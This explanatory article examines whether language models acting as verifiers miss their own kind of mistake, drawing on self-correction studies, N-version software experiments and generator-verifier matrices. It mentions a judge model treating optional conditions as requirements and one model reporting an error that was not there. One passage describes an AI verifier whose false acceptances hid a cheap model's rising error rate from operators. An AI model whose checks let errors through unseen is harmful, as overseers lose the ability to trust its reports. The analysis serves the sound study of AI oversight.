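# Do Language Models Miss Their Own Kind of Mistake? Checking One's Own Errors and Other Models' Errors

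## What does it mean for a model to miss its own kind of mistake?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to a prompt. People use these models to answer questions and write software, and increasingly to check the results by marking solutions right or wrong, reviewing code, or grading another model's output. The same model often does both jobs. If a gap in its knowledge or reasoning led it to a wrong answer, it still has that gap when it checks the answer, so it may miss its own mistakes more often than it misses other models' mistakes.

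In one school maths problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. Bags cost $2 each. The 0.75 already allows for the absent guests, so she needs 12 bags and spends $24. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an answer in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that time, counted the no-shows twice. The model took a quarter off the 16 guests, multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, and got nine bags and $18.

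Suppose someone pastes the problem and the $18 solution into a new conversation and asks the same model whether the solution is correct. It answers yes. A second model, which solves exactly as many problems of this sort, gets the same request and answers no. This example is hypothetical; in the real transcript, GPT-3.5 was told in the same conversation to find problems with its answer, and it did get to $24. The example shows the pattern at issue, but we couldn't tell from a single case why the first model answered yes.

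### Terms

The model that produces an answer is the generator, which some papers call the solver. The model that judges the answer is the verifier, and the answer it judges is the candidate. The verifier sees the question and the candidate but never the reference answer. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, the researchers label the generator's answer right or wrong against the reference. They then give it unchanged to the verifier in a fresh context, a new conversation that doesn't show how the answer was produced. The fresh context matters because a model that reviews its own answer in the same conversation also sees its earlier reasoning and may stick to it.

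A verifier can go wrong in two directions:

- false acceptance rate = Pr(verifier accepts | candidate is wrong)
- false rejection rate = Pr(verifier rejects | candidate is correct)

Papers usually call these the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), where "positive" means that the verifier accepted the answer. Neither number means much alone, since a verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers that a small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 line gave on hard competition mathematics. But it rejected 46% of all the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly one in seven correct answers.

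The candidates that a model verifies can be on-policy or off-policy. These terms come from reinforcement learning, where the policy is the thing that acts. An on-policy pool holds candidates that the verifying model produced itself, and an off-policy pool holds candidates from anywhere else, such as another model, a person, or deliberate editing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes a similar distinction between facts that a model samples from itself and facts that a user proposes to it. The share of wrong candidates in the model's own pool is the model's error rate, while in the other pool it depends on the users. If users are wrong one time in ten, a verifier that accepts every fact they propose is right 90% of the time.

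A text and the mistakes in it can also have different authors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had reviewers look for defects in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all of them, and each contained five planted errors. When the same model reviewed them, it was checking its own text for errors it had not made, so the pool is off-policy with respect to mistakes.

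Three more terms describe how generator and verifier are related. In self-verification, they are the same model. In intra-family verification, they are different models from the same line, such as a small and a large Llama 3. In cross-family verification, they come from different lines. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme for 37 models, but it treats a base model and the assistant trained from it as separate families, so a pair that most people would call close relatives can count as cross-family.

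### Four explanations for the same observation

Four different things could cause a model to accept most of its own wrong answers, and only one of them is blindness to its own kind of mistake.

The least interesting explanation is general leniency, where the verifier accepts nearly every answer. The six models that Jin and colleagues tested, all with published weights and all small (about eight billion parameters at most), accepted on average 71% of their own wrong answers about medical images. The researchers also took 68 yes/no questions on which one of the models, Phi-4-Multimodal, had already accepted one answer, and offered it the opposite answer. It accepted that as well in 63 of them. Leniency is enough to explain why a model like this accepts its own errors, without any special weakness for them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared far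 stronger model judges with human graders on long tasks and found that they ranged from strict to permissive. GPT-5.4 was on the strict side in coding, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements. The test for leniency is to give the verifier wrong answers from other sources and see whether it accepts those just as readily.

A generator may also make errors that any verifier would find hard to catch. Rajput and colleagues used one verifier, gpt-4o-mini, to check answers from Qwen2.5 models of increasing size on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (half a billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter one; from 7 billion upwards, the rate was flat within the noise. The verifier came from a different company, so it was never checking its own work. It accepted more wrong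 answers from stronger models because their mistakes were subtler. The study used only one verifier and roughly 70 to 170 wrong answers per model, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the gap between the small and large models is well outside the error bars. In studies of self-checking, a strong model is therefore checking some of the most deceptive errors, and could have a high false acceptance rate without being especially bad at spotting its own mistakes. One way to test for this is to give the same wrong answers to several unrelated verifiers and see whether they also accept an unusually large share.

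Another possible explanation is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text whether or not the text is correct, which might come only from familiar phrasing. Self-preference is enough to explain the result if the verifier favours its own correct answers over other models' correct answers by as much as it favours its own wrong answers over their wrong ones. Jin and colleagues made this comparison and found that verifiers did favour their own correct answers, but on average favoured their own wrong answers more.

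The own-error effect is the extra chance that a verifier accepts a wrong candidate because it produced that candidate itself. To test for it, researchers have every model judge every model's wrong answers (a generator–verifier matrix) and check whether each model accepts its own more often than would be expected from how lenient it usually is and how convincing its errors usually are. Jin and colleagues found such an excess in all six of their models. Self-preference, such as favoring its own phrasing, could also make a model accept more of its own wrong answers, so the test needs a comparison on correct answers as well.

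Rajput and colleagues describe one way a real own-error effect could arise. If bad reasoning looks right to a model with certain habits from its training, it will also look right to a verifier with similar habits. This can happen even if the verifier doesn't recognise its own writing.

In the gift bag example, the second model rejected $18, which counts against the idea that everyone misses the double counting. Three explanations remain: the first model might accept almost any tidy solution, favor the way this one is written, or repeat the same mistake when it checks the sum. The two models' equal accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because models that solve problems equally well can differ widely in how readily they accept an answer. To find out, one would have to show the first model someone else's wrong answers, along with some correct answers, including its own.

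### Where the question comes up

The plainest setting is selection among many attempts. In best-of-N selection a generator produces N candidates and a verifier picks one; in rejection sampling the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts. Lu and colleagues point out that, with unlimited tries, the accuracy of rejection sampling converges on the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If the generator is right with probability *a*, and the verifier accepts a share *T* of correct candidates and a share *F* of wrong ones, then

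precision = *aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

and the benefit of having a verifier, which they call verifier gain, is this precision minus *a*. Some invented numbers show how much hangs on *F*. Let the generator be right 60% of the time and let the verifier accept 90% of correct answers. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, precision is 82% and the gain is 22 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain shrinks to about 6 points. At 90% it is zero, and all the extra sampling has bought nothing. So a verifier that looks good on other models' mistakes can be nearly worthless on the generator's, if the generator happens to be itself.

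In a self-correction loop, the generator revises its answer based on the verifier's verdict. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the generator gets false feedback that nothing needs fixing. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five turns, with each of their small models verifying its own answers. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. In 87.7% of the trajectories that began with a wrong answer, the verifier judged a wrong answer "correct" at least once.

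When a model writes code, choosing who reviews it is a practical matter. A developer whose assistant has just written a module can ask for a review in the same conversation, open a new session with the same model, or send the code to a different company's model. Song notes that coding assistants have begun to build in the last option. Whether using another company's model is worth the trouble depends partly on whether a new session with the same model would still miss the same mistakes as the session that wrote the code.

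Human oversight also depends on a model's ability to catch errors whenever people read its verdicts instead of the work itself. Rajput and colleagues studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers most queries and a verifier decides which ones need an expensive model. In their experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered, gpt-4o-mini checked the answers, and the cheap model was retrained each round on the expensive model's corrections. The verifier's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3% throughout, while the rate measured against reference answers ranged from 14% to 32%. The retraining was damaging the cheap model, but an operator who watched only the verifier's figure would not have noticed. This was a single training run, and it is not evidence for an own-error effect because the generator and verifier were different models. It does show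 how a high false acceptance rate can hide errors from an operator.

Switching to a better judge mostly changes which errors get through. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared three strong 2026 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the sets of cases they misjudged overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

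### The self-correction debate of 2023 and 2024

Researchers initially hoped that models could largely fix their own mistakes, because recognising an error seemed easier than avoiding it. In 2023 several methods, among them Self-Refine and Reflexion, reported gains from having a model criticise its own answer and try again. Huang and colleagues found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Without it, after two rounds of self-review, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Other gains came from first prompts that left out part of the task, which the review prompt then supplied. Having several copies of a model debate also did worse than taking a majority vote over the same number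 of answers (83.0% against 88.2% with nine answers each). Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found no reliable case of a model correcting itself by prompting alone in general tasks. Self-correction worked when the answer split into parts that were easy to check, when a reliable outside tool such as a code interpreter supplied the feedback, or when the model had been trained on a large set of examples. They concluded that finding the error was the bottleneck, since models could usually repair a mistake once someone had reliably pointed it out.

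These results are easy to overinterpret. They come from models that are now several generations old, and accuracy after self-review combines false acceptances, false rejections and failed corrections. In another transcript from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly works out that Terry, who eats two yogurts a day at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that was not there. This false rejection is close to the opposite of missing one's own errors, and on GSM8K GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The gift-bag correction came after the same instruction, so it is weaker evidence that the model can recognize its own mistakes.

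Neither Huang and colleagues nor Kamoi and colleagues compared how well a model finds its own errors with how well it finds anyone else's. Huang and colleagues had each model review the answer it had just given, in the same conversation, and their debates were among copies of one model. Kamoi and colleagues reasonably left correction by a different model out of their main analysis, because it cannot show whether a model improves on its own first attempt. Song finds that neither the work on self-correction nor the work on self-preference compares a reviewer in the original conversation with one in a fresh session or with a different model. The results of 2023 and 2024 are therefore equally compatible with models being worse at finding their own mistakes than others' and with models being just as bad at finding both.

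## Why would a model's checking fail where its answering failed?

Checking an answer often means working out the question again. The simplest kind of verifier solves the question without looking at the candidate answer, then accepts the candidate if the two answers match. Most verifiers built from language models also read the candidate, though Jin and colleagues did try hiding it from their medical-image models. We start with the simplest kind because we can calculate how it behaves.

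A re-solving verifier accepts a wrong answer only if it arrives at the same wrong answer itself. In the gift bag problem, it would have to count the no-shows twice and get $18. If it got $24, or made a different mistake and got $20, it would reject the candidate. A model that always outputs its most probable answer would get $18 every time. But models usually sample their answers with some randomness, so the result depends on how often the model repeats the mistake.

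### Two attempts at the same question

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Each extra version costs about as much as the first, so the technique was used mostly in safety-critical software. Now that language models write code cheaply, people have started experimenting with it again.

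Some engineers also wanted to use pairs of programs for testing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes their argument that, because working out the correct output for every test takes a lot of effort, a team could write two programs, run both on a very large number of inputs, and treat the output as correct whenever they agree. A re-solving verifier works the same way, with models instead of programs. If both programs make the same mistake, this kind of testing doesn't catch it.

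If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together on one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually too optimistic, even when the teams never talk to each other. They define θ(x) as the share of all the programmers one might have hired whose program would fail on input x. For a language model, x is a question and θ(x) is the chance that a fresh attempt at it fails. Two separate attempts at x both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all questions this is E[θ²], and the definition of variance gives

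E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

The term (E θ)² is the one-in-a-million figure, the rate of double failures if the two attempts had nothing to do with each other. Variance is never negative, so double failures are at least that common. They are exactly that common only if every question is equally hard. Dividing by E θ gives the chance that a second attempt fails when the first one did:

Pr(second fails | first failed) = E θ + Var θ / E θ

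Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if their results were independent. The difference arises because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

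The difference can be much bigger than one percentage point. Eckhardt and Lee lacked data, so they made up a distribution in which almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even on the worst inputs only one program in ten fails. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. With a majority vote among five versions, failures became about a hundred times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, failures would have become more than a hundred thousand times rarer.

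Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different methods. If A and B are the two methods, then

E[θ_A θ_B] = E θ_A · E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same questions, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. So two attempts by different methods, unlike two attempts by the same method, can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

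Using two methods also can't do worse than the average of using either one twice, because θ_A θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². But B is not always a better checker for A than A itself. If B is much weaker than A, it may fail on nearly everything that A fails on and on much else.

### An example with numbers

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each have their own hard fifth of the questions. Each model fails 75% of the time on its hard fifth and 5% of the time on the rest. Both therefore get 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 19% of questions wrong, and they would have the same score on a leaderboard.

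Suppose A answers a question and then solves it again in a fresh context. Both attempts fail on 0.2 × 0.75² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 11.45% of questions. A's usual error rate is 19%, so it errs again on 11.45/19 ≈ 60% of the questions it got wrong, about three times its usual rate. This is because 79% of A's errors come from the fifth of questions that are hard for it, so the first error is strong evidence that the question is hard.

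B's error rate on the questions A got wrong depends on how many of B's hard questions are also hard for A. If half of them are, both models fail on 6.55% of all questions, so B errs on 34% of the questions A got wrong. If none are, B errs on 9% of the questions A got wrong. This is below B's usual 19% because most of A's errors are then on questions that are easy for B.

For a false acceptance, the two wrong answers also have to match. Suppose that on a hard question, 80% of a model's wrong answers are one tempting mistake, and that no other wrong answers ever coincide. Two errors by A on the same hard question then match 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If B finds the same mistake tempting on the questions that are hard for both, we get:

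| Who re-solves the question | Errs, given that A erred | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 38% | 9% |
| B, half its hard questions also hard for A | 34% | 19% | 15% |
| B, no hard questions in common with A | 9% | 0% | 21% |

If B's tempting mistake were different from A's, the false acceptance rate in the middle row would also fall to zero, even though B would answer wrongly just as often. So two models can get the same questions wrong and still be good at catching each other's errors, as long as they make different mistakes.

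When A gets a question wrong, its chance of getting it wrong again is 41 points above its usual 19%. B's chance of error on the same questions rises by 15 points, because some questions are hard for both models. The remaining 26 points of A's increase come from A's own weak spots, and would appear as the own-error effect with this kind of verifier.

B also rejects more of A's correct answers, since it sometimes errs where A was right. When both models check by re-solving, A accepts 91% of its own correct answers and B accepts 85% of them (middle row). An experimenter could mistake this difference for self-preference, but A's writing style plays no part in it. B is still the better checker because it rejects A's wrong answers more often than A does, and that gap is much larger. Of the answers B accepts, 95% are right, compared to 91% for A and 81% with no checking.

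If A answers each question three times and we take the majority answer, its error rate falls from 19% to about 17%. With more attempts the error rate rises again, towards 20%, because A is wrong three times out of four on the hard fifth of its questions, and a large enough vote gets all of those wrong. Eckhardt and Lee prove for programs in general that, as the number of versions grows, the vote fails on every input where more than half of the versions fail.

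### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Graduate students and advanced undergraduates at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They collected 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

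They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. Each input required 241 results, and they counted a program as failing on that input if any result was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 that Knight and Leveson's statistical test implies for independent failures. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all 323 of them. Since the Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, we would expect less than one overlap by chance.

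Some of the joint failures happened because several programmers had the same wrong idea. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one handled only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. But programmers with the same misconception didn't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but made two programs fail together on only eight inputs.

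About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and Knight and Leveson suggest two reasons. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the programmers did give similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them. One-off slips may also be easy to catch with a compiler or a few tests, which would leave mostly common misconceptions. Similarly, if a language model checks its work before answering, the remaining errors might be the ones its checking is worst at finding, and a second check by the same model would then catch few of them.

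The experiment used one fairly small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside university. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The 1,255 figure is the number of inputs on which two programs both failed, even if their wrong outputs differed, so it corresponds to the "errs, given that A erred" column in the table, not to false acceptance.

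A second attempt by the same program can still help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, describes a follow-up in which Ammann and Knight took programs from the same experiment and reran them on slightly changed versions of inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, a program failed again 0% to 99% of the time. Some faults affect only a few inputs, so a small change avoids them, while others affect a whole region of inputs. Similarly, re-solving a question could remove a model's careless slips but leave its misconceptions.

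### Checks that are not second attempts

You can check many answers without solving the problem again. Solving x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 takes some skill, but to check that 3 is a solution you only have to substitute it and see that 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged.

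Littlewood and Miller's formula also applies if A is a model solving the equation and B is the same model substituting the result. The chance of an arithmetic slip during substitution depends little on how hard the root was to find, so the covariance is close to zero. If the model gets the substitution wrong 2% of the time, it will accept at most about 2% of its wrong roots, even if it is very bad at solving cubic equations. Littlewood and colleagues ask the same about any software safeguard, namely how likely it is to fail on the occasions when it is needed.

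But these checks catch only some kinds of mistake. Substituting 3 into the equation doesn't tell you that 1 and 2 are also solutions. In the gift bag problem, a model could confirm that 12 × 0.75 is 9 and that nine bags cost $18, and still miss the mistake in how it turned the story into a sum. To catch that, it has to reread the story, and it may well misread it in the same way. A model that misunderstood what a program was supposed to do may write tests with the same misunderstanding. If a model has the date of a treaty wrong, it has nothing to check the date against unless it can look it up.

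We would therefore expect models to miss their own errors most often on questions of memory and interpretation, and least often on questions where a mechanical test exists. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' finding that self-correction worked when the answer had parts that were easy to check.

In practice, most verifiers read the candidate and do some mixture of re-solving and checking. The formulas don't strictly apply to them, because the second attempt depends on what the first one wrote. Reading the candidate can help if it contains a visibly bad step, but can hurt if the verifier accepts a plausible argument it wouldn't have come up with itself.

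### How often do real models make the same mistake?

If different models got the same questions wrong in the same way, switching to another verifier would help little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. Part of the data came from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and covered 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

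Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Some pairs of language models agreed for no obvious reason. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a direct relationship between them.

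Part of the 60% probably reflects how people write multiple-choice questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, models that err will tend to pick it even if they have little else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. The measure also leaves out how often the second model errs, which affects a re-solving verifier's false acceptance rate just as much. In the example above, B erred on 34% of the questions that A got wrong. If their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, B would accept about 20% of A's errors.

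Kim and colleagues also tested a re-solving verifier on these data. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked every other model's answer right if it matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and several greatly overrated models from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

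Some of the overlap comes from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with over 12,000 questions, and found 160 that every model missed. If each model had failed independently on 60% of questions, all 37 would miss the same question about once in 160 million. But of the seven questions where at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, six had either a wrong answer key or more than one right option. A verifier that accepts the "wrong" answer to such a question isn't making a mistake. Bradley thinks these questions are the exception, but they matter most in the extreme cases where every model seems to have the same blind spot.

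He also ran a small test of how much one model's choices vary. He took nine reading questions, removed the passage each was about, and asked OpenAI's gpt-4o each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them it picked the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. The questions are hardly fair without the passage, but the test shows that repeated sampling doesn't necessarily produce varied answers.

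More recent models also make many of the same errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM, because the 87% is averaged over questions and the 60% over pairs of models. An average over questions can be high if many of the questions were missed by only one or two models.

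A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors and conclude that voting does not help. But the vote did about nine points better than the average model, which got only about 75%. It would have had difficulty beating the best model because two of the voters scored below 60%.

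They also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers but can't agree on them. This is weak evidence, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess 98.7% of the time. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a document that the models didn't have, and the authors classify two others as ambiguous or a matter of contested doctrine. The remaining two look more like a real shared weakness, since the models chose one of the specific options when the right answer was "both" or "none".

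### Errors that a model repeats every time

Other studies suggest that models have many errors of their own. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions to which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took a model's most probable answer to a trivia or science question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same thing as the original. In the terms used above, these are questions where θ(x) is close to one and the wrong answer never changes.

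The tests covered open-weight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of errors as models get bigger, at least in this range, which stops well short of today's frontier.

The usual ways of detecting errors did much worse on self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy, for example, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but 0.46 on self-consistent ones. This is expected, because the method looks for disagreement and self-consistent errors show none. Asking the model directly whether its answer was true doesn't rely on disagreement, but it also worked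 less well on these errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, it scored 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

Encouragingly, different models tend to have different self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. A verifier that re-solved these questions with Qwen2.5-14B itself would accept nearly all of the errors. This gap is partly due to selection, because Tan and colleagues chose questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, and it would be smaller for the model's errors in general.

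The 9.6% is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because the two figures are shares of different sets of questions. The 60% is the share of matching wrong answers among questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of the questions that one model got wrong, including any that the other got right. A question counted toward it only if Llama3.1-70B also erred, gave the same wrong answer, and did so consistently. If a second model errs on 34% of the first one's errors, as B did in the example, and its wrong answer matches 60% of the time, the two share a wrong answer on about 20% of the first model's errors. If the second model gives that answer consistently in half of those cases, the share falls to about 10%.

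The question format also affects how often two models make the same error. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong will often pick the same one by chance. A trivia question with a free-text answer has an almost unlimited number of wrong answers, so two unrelated errors would almost never match. By that standard, 9.6% is a lot of agreement, even though Llama doesn't share most of Qwen's consistent errors and so could catch them.

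Tan and colleagues used this to build a better detector. A common way to detect errors is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal activations while it answers. They added a second probe, trained on the activations of a different model as it reads the same answer, and combined the two scores. On self-consistent errors in science questions, this raised the detection score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.79 to 0.87.

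It's less clear that the second model has to come from a different family. On the science questions, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 0.825 at detecting that model's self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.836 if it was another Qwen and 0.845 if it was a Llama. With a model of about 70 billion parameters, the score was 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. Using a different family added about 0.01 in each comparison, and using the larger model added about 0.03. Training these probes also requires labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so the gains don't show that the second model would have caught the same errors if simply asked to check the answer.

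## How can an experiment isolate blindness to one's own errors?

Researchers need to separate blindness to one's own errors from general leniency and from errors that would fool any verifier. To do this, they have several models answer the same questions and keep the wrong answers. Every model then judges every wrong answer in a fresh context, with the same prompt, which doesn't name the model that wrote the answer. The results form a generator–verifier matrix, with a row for each verifier and a column for each generator. Each entry is a false acceptance rate, the fraction of that generator's wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The diagonal entries measure how often models accept their own errors.

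### Two models

Suppose that models A and B produce this matrix (the numbers are invented):

| Verifier | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 35% |

A accepts more of its own errors than of B's, so it seems blind to itself. But B also accepts more of A's errors than of its own, and by a wider margin. A's errors fool both models. To allow for this, we add up the two diagonal entries and subtract the other two:

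contrast = (A judging A + B judging B) − (A judging B + B judging A)

Here the difference is (60 + 35) − (50 + 55) = −10 points. Taken together, the two models are slightly better at catching their own errors than we would expect from how lenient they are and how deceptive the errors are.

To see why the contrast works, assume that each entry is a sum of separate parts:

F(V, G) = m + l_V + d_G + s_V (the last only if V = G)

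Here F(V, G) is the rate at which verifier V accepts wrong answers from generator G, m is a baseline, l_V is V's leniency, d_G is how deceptive G's errors are to all verifiers, and s_V is V's own-error effect. Each model's leniency appears once in the added terms and once in the subtracted terms, so it cancels, as does its deceptiveness, leaving s_A + s_B.

Now suppose the matrix is:

| Verifier | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
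|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |

The contrast is (50 + 50) − (50 + 30) = +20 points, so at least one of the two models shows an own-error effect, even though A seems even-handed because it accepts half of both models' errors.

We can't tell which model is blind to its own errors. Perhaps the two are equally lenient and B's errors are 20 points more deceptive than A's. Without any blindness, A would then accept its own errors 20 points less often than B's. It doesn't, so the whole effect is A's. Or perhaps the errors are equally deceptive and B is 20 points stricter than A. B would then be expected to accept 30% of its own errors, but it accepts 50%, so the whole effect is B's. Any other combination of differences in deceptiveness and strictness that adds up to 20 points fits just as well.

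A third model, C, can help show whether A or B has the own-error effect. If C accepts 25% of A's errors and 45% of B's, then B's errors are probably more deceptive, and A has the effect. If C accepts 35% of both, B has the effect. This works only if C is about equally related to A and B. If C were a sibling of B, it might accept B's errors because it shares B's blind spots, and we would wrongly attribute the effect to A.

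If each of the three models checks its own errors and those of the other two, the matrix has nine entries and the formula has eight unknowns: the baseline, two differences in leniency, two in deceptiveness, and three own-error effects. We can then estimate each model's own-error effect separately and use the remaining entry to test whether the effects add, as the formula assumes.

### More models, and a regression

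The same change in odds moves an acceptance rate by fewer percentage points near 0% or 100%, so the contrast can be nonzero even when there is no own-error effect. Suppose B accepts half of its own errors, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that A is more lenient, with four times B's odds of accepting any error, and that A's errors are more deceptive, which multiplies any verifier's odds by four. Then A accepts 80% of B's errors, B accepts 80% of A's, and A accepts 94% of its own (16 to 1). Neither model has an own-error effect, but the contrast is (94 + 50) − (80 + 80) = −16 points.

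A contrast in percentage points can therefore hide an own-error effect in models that accept most of what they check. Multiplying the two diagonal odds and dividing by the product of the other two avoids this problem. The result is 1 in this example, as it should be. It is 0.66 for the matrix with a contrast of −10 and 2.3 for the one with +20, so the two methods agree on the direction for both matrices.

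Jin and colleagues used a regression to do this for six models at once. Their matrix has 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions about medical images, each judged by all six models, for 122,364 verdicts in total. The regression predicts the log odds that a verifier accepts a wrong answer from:

- the verifier, which captures leniency
- the generator, which captures how deceptive its errors are
- the dataset the question came from
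- a separate "self" term for each verifier, which applies only when it judges its own answer

The self term gives an odds ratio. A value of 2 means the verifier's odds of accepting an error double when the error is its own, after allowing for the other terms.

The regression also has a term for each question, since some questions produce errors that nearly every verifier accepts, and a term for each combination of question and verifier. The combination term stops the regression from treating several verdicts by one verifier on one question as independent evidence, but it may also absorb some of the effect. If a model lacks knowledge of a topic, it might accept any wrong answer to a question on it, including other models' answers. The regression can attribute this to the combination term, even though the same lack of knowledge also led the model to accept its own error. The self term would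 then understate how much a different verifier would help.

Self-preference would also show up in the self term. To test for it, Jin and colleagues made a second, smaller matrix of 1,200 answers, half of them correct and half wrong for each model on each dataset.

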